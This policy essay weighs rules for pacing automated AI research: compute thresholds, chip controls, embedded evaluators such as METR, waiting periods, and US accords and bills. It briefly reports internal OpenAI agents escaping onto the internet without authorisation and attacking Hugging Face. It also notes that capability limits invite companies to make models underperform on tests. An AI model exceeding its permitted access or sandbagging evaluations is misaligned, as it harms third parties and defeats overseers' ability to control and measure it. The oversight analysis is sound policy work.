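If growth in compute drives progress towards transformative AI, developers will need data centres and power stations that take years to build and are hard to hide. Governments can therefore see which few companies might train a transformative model and roughly when.

The EU AI Act uses this visibility. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to assess the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Regulators can therefore ask for advance notice of large training runs.

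Better methods quickly make such a threshold less effective. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so after two years a developer can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pre-training reduce the compute needed by another factor of three each year. Together, these would lower the requirement to about 10²³ FLOP after two years. DeepSeek's R1 already illustrates the problem, since it reportedly took a quarter of GPT-4's compute, which would be about half the EU threshold. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

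The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, so a fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Regulators could raise the threshold every year to follow the frontier if they want to know who might build TAI first. If they are worried about people misusing a particular ability, they would instead have to lower it every year until it covered university laboratories, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

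A draft US bill would impose duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The earnings threshold fits a pathway on which only rich companies can compete. But the bill would miss a laboratory that was funded by investors, sold nothing and used all its models for research. On a research-led pathway, that laboratory might matter most.

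Export controls on AI chips work through the same scarcity. Suppose the controls leave a rival country with a tenth of the leader's chips, but the rival copies every new method at once. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the rival is about ten months behind. If automated research raises growth to 120-fold a year, as in the earlier New Engine example, the rival is less than six months behind. Chip controls therefore delay a rival less on a research-led pathway, unless the leader can also keep its methods secret.

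In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep its export controls while working with China on safety. In 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but his argument is relevant on any pathway long enough for China to catch up in manufacturing. It has much less force if TAI arrives by 2030.

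### Automated research calls for rules inside the laboratory

On a research-led pathway, the decisive change could come when a laboratory hands most of its research to AI, possibly on chips it already owns and without new construction. The public might learn of this only when much better products appeared. In that case, rules that apply only once a company releases a model would take effect too late.

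An incident in July 2026 shows why unreleased systems matter. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, with no customer involved.

Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercial models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants companies to carry them out before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*.

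*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) has the most detailed list of what laboratories should report. More than 20 researchers wrote the paper, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, all in a personal capacity. They want governments to know how much research AI does, how fast models are improving, how companies divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, none of which governments could learn by counting chips.

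Companies could leave things out of their reports, so outside evaluators need to work within the companies. Anthropic said in October 2026 that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The METR employees still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

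Keeping the architecture secret is understandable, but it makes it harder to judge how much of Anthropic's progress comes from better algorithms and how long that can continue. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

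Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a simpler objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would still rather have them than no one. METR learned more about Anthropic's pace from the inside than the public had from years of benchmarks, but a small team can hardly check every training run while automated researchers are starting new ones around the clock.

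Security against theft also becomes more important. A stolen ordinary model will soon be out of date, but someone who steals an automated researcher can copy it onto their own chips and start their own research loop. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to work on security. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that Anthropic's systems had not been ready to protect such a model.

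Laboratories need some safeguards in place before they automate their research, because people may no longer be able to follow the work afterwards. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If an engineer approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day without reading them closely, the laboratory complies with the wording of the red line without getting the protection it was meant to provide.

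### Would limits on compute slow automated research?

The effect of a government limit depends on what it covers. A cap on the size of a single training run would leave most research compute unrestricted, since final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Such a cap would slow research only if small experiments can't show which methods work in large models.

Whether a freeze on new chips would stop an explosion depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Estimates of σ conflict, so it is unclear whether a freeze would work.

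Cutting the chips that a laboratory already uses for research is more reliable. In the earlier example, labour and compute have equal weights and AI has multiplied the labour by 100. Halving just the compute for experiments halves the laboratory's research effort if σ is 0.5, but lowers it by only 5% if σ is 2. But automated researchers also run on chips. If the government halves all research compute, the laboratory can run only half as many of them, and its research effort halves whatever σ is.

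Even that would only delay an explosion. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of 6 months, the whole series of doublings would take 40 months instead of 20. A government would also need inspectors inside the data centres, because chips used to run AI researchers look much the same from outside as chips used to serve customers.

Limits on compute probably work better now than they would later. If Anthropic's research loop is as strong as METR's main estimate implies, it would fade within months without more chips and staff. If the loop grows strong enough to sustain itself, freezing compute would remove only one source of progress.

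### How well would a waiting period work?

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days and may lengthen it.

The length of the wait matters. If each generation of AI has to wait before it works on the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. If each generation doubled effective compute, the yearly increase could be 67-millionfold, 64-fold or 16-fold, respectively. These are upper limits, since training also takes time. A 90-day wait would hold this kind of loop near the ordinary pace, which was fifteenfold a year in the earlier examples, while a 14-day wait would hardly restrain it.

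A company could also get around the limit by making each step bigger. If every generation brought three doublings instead of one, a 90-day wait would allow 4,000-fold growth. The rule would not cover better prompts or software around an existing model. Regulators would also have to decide when a retrained model counts as new.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions other restrictions, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and enforced pauses at certain levels. These would catch bigger steps, but they depend on measuring capability, which would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on the chosen test. According to thezvi, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text. Perplexity would reflect better pre-training, whether from chips or from ideas, but it would miss most gains from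 reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Why a lead can grow when both forces act

Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months ahead. While effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the leader has about four times as much as its rival. Once both have automated their research and effective compute grows 400-fold a year, the same six-month lead gives it 20 times as much.

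The lead may also grow, because the leader can use its better models to earn more, buy more chips and run more experiments. It might keep its best models to itself so that rivals can't study them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that modest leads could become decisive, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict. A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to act before it does.

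Different kinds of organisation could lead at different stages. Davidson and colleagues describe three types of intelligence explosion. One driven by software alone would favour whoever owns the best models and the chips to run them. One that also involved progress in chip technology would give chipmakers more power. If AI also sped up chip production, countries that can build factories quickly would gain, and a lead in software might matter less. On a short timeline, faster chip production would probably come too late to help the software leader's rivals.

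Governments would have the least time to respond if compute and recursive improvement both drove progress, because a strong self-improvement loop would have plenty of chips from the start. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports that in one scenario in the September paper, a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. Institutions' fixed schedules are longer than this. For example, the US drug regulator must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why its meeting on the first Pfizer Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. In September 2026 the House of Representatives had one week to act on AI before a break that lasted until after the November elections.

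Outsiders might also not notice the decisive weeks. A government could see a laboratory's new data centre open on schedule without knowing that the laboratory had switched its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. Construction gives years of notice that such a switch could happen, but little information about when.

### The case against early restrictions

If strong bottlenecks hold AI back, most of these rules would come too early. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who think using AI tools in human-led research matters about as much as replacing paper with spreadsheets. The September paper also acknowledges that bottlenecks could prevent an explosion.

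On this view, progress will spread out over many years, and governments can deal with problems as they appear. Early restrictions would then have drawbacks. If a laboratory needs six months for each generation of models and must pause AI-assisted research for a 90-day waiting period, each generation would take about nine months. The actual delay would be shorter, since staff and older models could continue working, but patients would still wait longer for any treatments the new models helped to find. Rules written for the systems of 2026 might also fit later systems poorly.

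A country that slows down alone could lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is one reason Amodei rejects a full pause. The case for slowing down is strongest on the combined pathway, but so is the objection to doing it alone, because a lost lead may be impossible to regain. On a slow pathway, there is time to catch up.

Other critics dispute the motives behind the proposals, though a rule can work even if its proponents have bad motives. After Anthropic's Clark and Favaro suggested a temporary slowdown in June 2026, Donald Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of asking the government to save people from Anthropic itself. The researcher Gary Marcus called the suggestion rhetoric that required no sacrifice ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Marcus's objection is weaker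 now that Anthropic has delayed a training run, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company of its size.

In September, Trump objected that industry leaders don't normally ask for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Congress asked Huang about AI later in the year. By thezvi's account, he mostly said he didn't know or couldn't recall, so his testimony added little to the argument about pacing.

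I think the case for strong bottlenecks is a good reason not to impose long waits immediately. It is a much weaker argument against reporting and outside evaluation, which are not very burdensome and would show whether the bottlenecks are as strong as the critics expect.

### What has happened so far

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a pause. One comment published with the statement warns that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

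Amodei followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and wider global cooperation. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to accept evaluators too. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator.

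On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing calls for a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. Huang was among the signatories. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training as well as deployment, so it covers some of what could go wrong before release. But it sets no common testing method and no limit on the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

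In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for laws. Besides risk assessments, evaluators and a waiting period, he wants independent tests, government power to block models that fail them as unsafe, and safety standards that companies must meet before advancing further. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Some critics think they fall far short of what is needed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

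Another bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A third, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems. Both would help only if officials learned of the danger in time. On a research-led pathway, they probably wouldn't without someone inside the company.

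These measures rest on different assumptions about how TAI will arrive:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Pathway it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | EU law | Compute-led | Misses efficient models and research on existing chips |
| Chip export controls | US policy | Compute-led and combined | Buy less time if rivals can steal methods |
| Revenue trigger | US draft bill | Compute-led | Misses laboratories that sell nothing |
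| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic; announced by OpenAI | Research-led and combined | Small teams, chosen by the company |
| Acceleration threshold | Anthropic's own policy | Research-led and combined | Anthropic judges when it has crossed it |
| Waiting period | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 proposed | Research-led and combined | Limits the number of steps, not their size |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Any | Doesn't limit the pace |
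| Ban on superintelligence | Announced bill | Any | Needs a test that identifies superintelligence beforehand |

Anthropic's acceleration threshold presupposes a research loop because it counts faster progress only if automation is a plausible cause. A laboratory that doubled its rate of progress by buying chips would not cross it. The safeguards tied to the threshold, better security and closer monitoring of AI research, would be useful whatever caused the acceleration, so it seems odd to make them depend on the cause.

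### Measures worth taking on every pathway

Security is worth paying for on every pathway. If progress comes mainly from compute, security protects a model that cost billions of dollars to train. If it comes mainly from recursive improvement, security keeps thieves from getting AI that can do the work of a research staff. Reporting from inside laboratories is also useful on every pathway, because governments could use it to identify which pathway they are on and drop rules that don't fit.

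The September paper recommends plans for handling major cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and sudden job losses. These would be useful even if TAI took decades, and making them requires no agreement about σ or r. The paper also recommends developing ways to verify an international agreement before anyone needs one. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use of a data centre without seeing trade secrets, and nobody is likely to work out how to do that during a crisis.

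Governments could prepare the stricter measures in the same way. A legislature could pass a 90-day waiting period now, to take effect only when outside evaluators find that AI has made a laboratory's progress, say, three times as fast as before. The law would impose almost no burden if bottlenecks keep progress slow, and if progress speeds up, the waiting period could begin even when the legislature is out of session. The trigger would be difficult to define, since METR's estimates of this speedup for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The law would have to specify how evaluators measure the speedup and who decides when they disagree.
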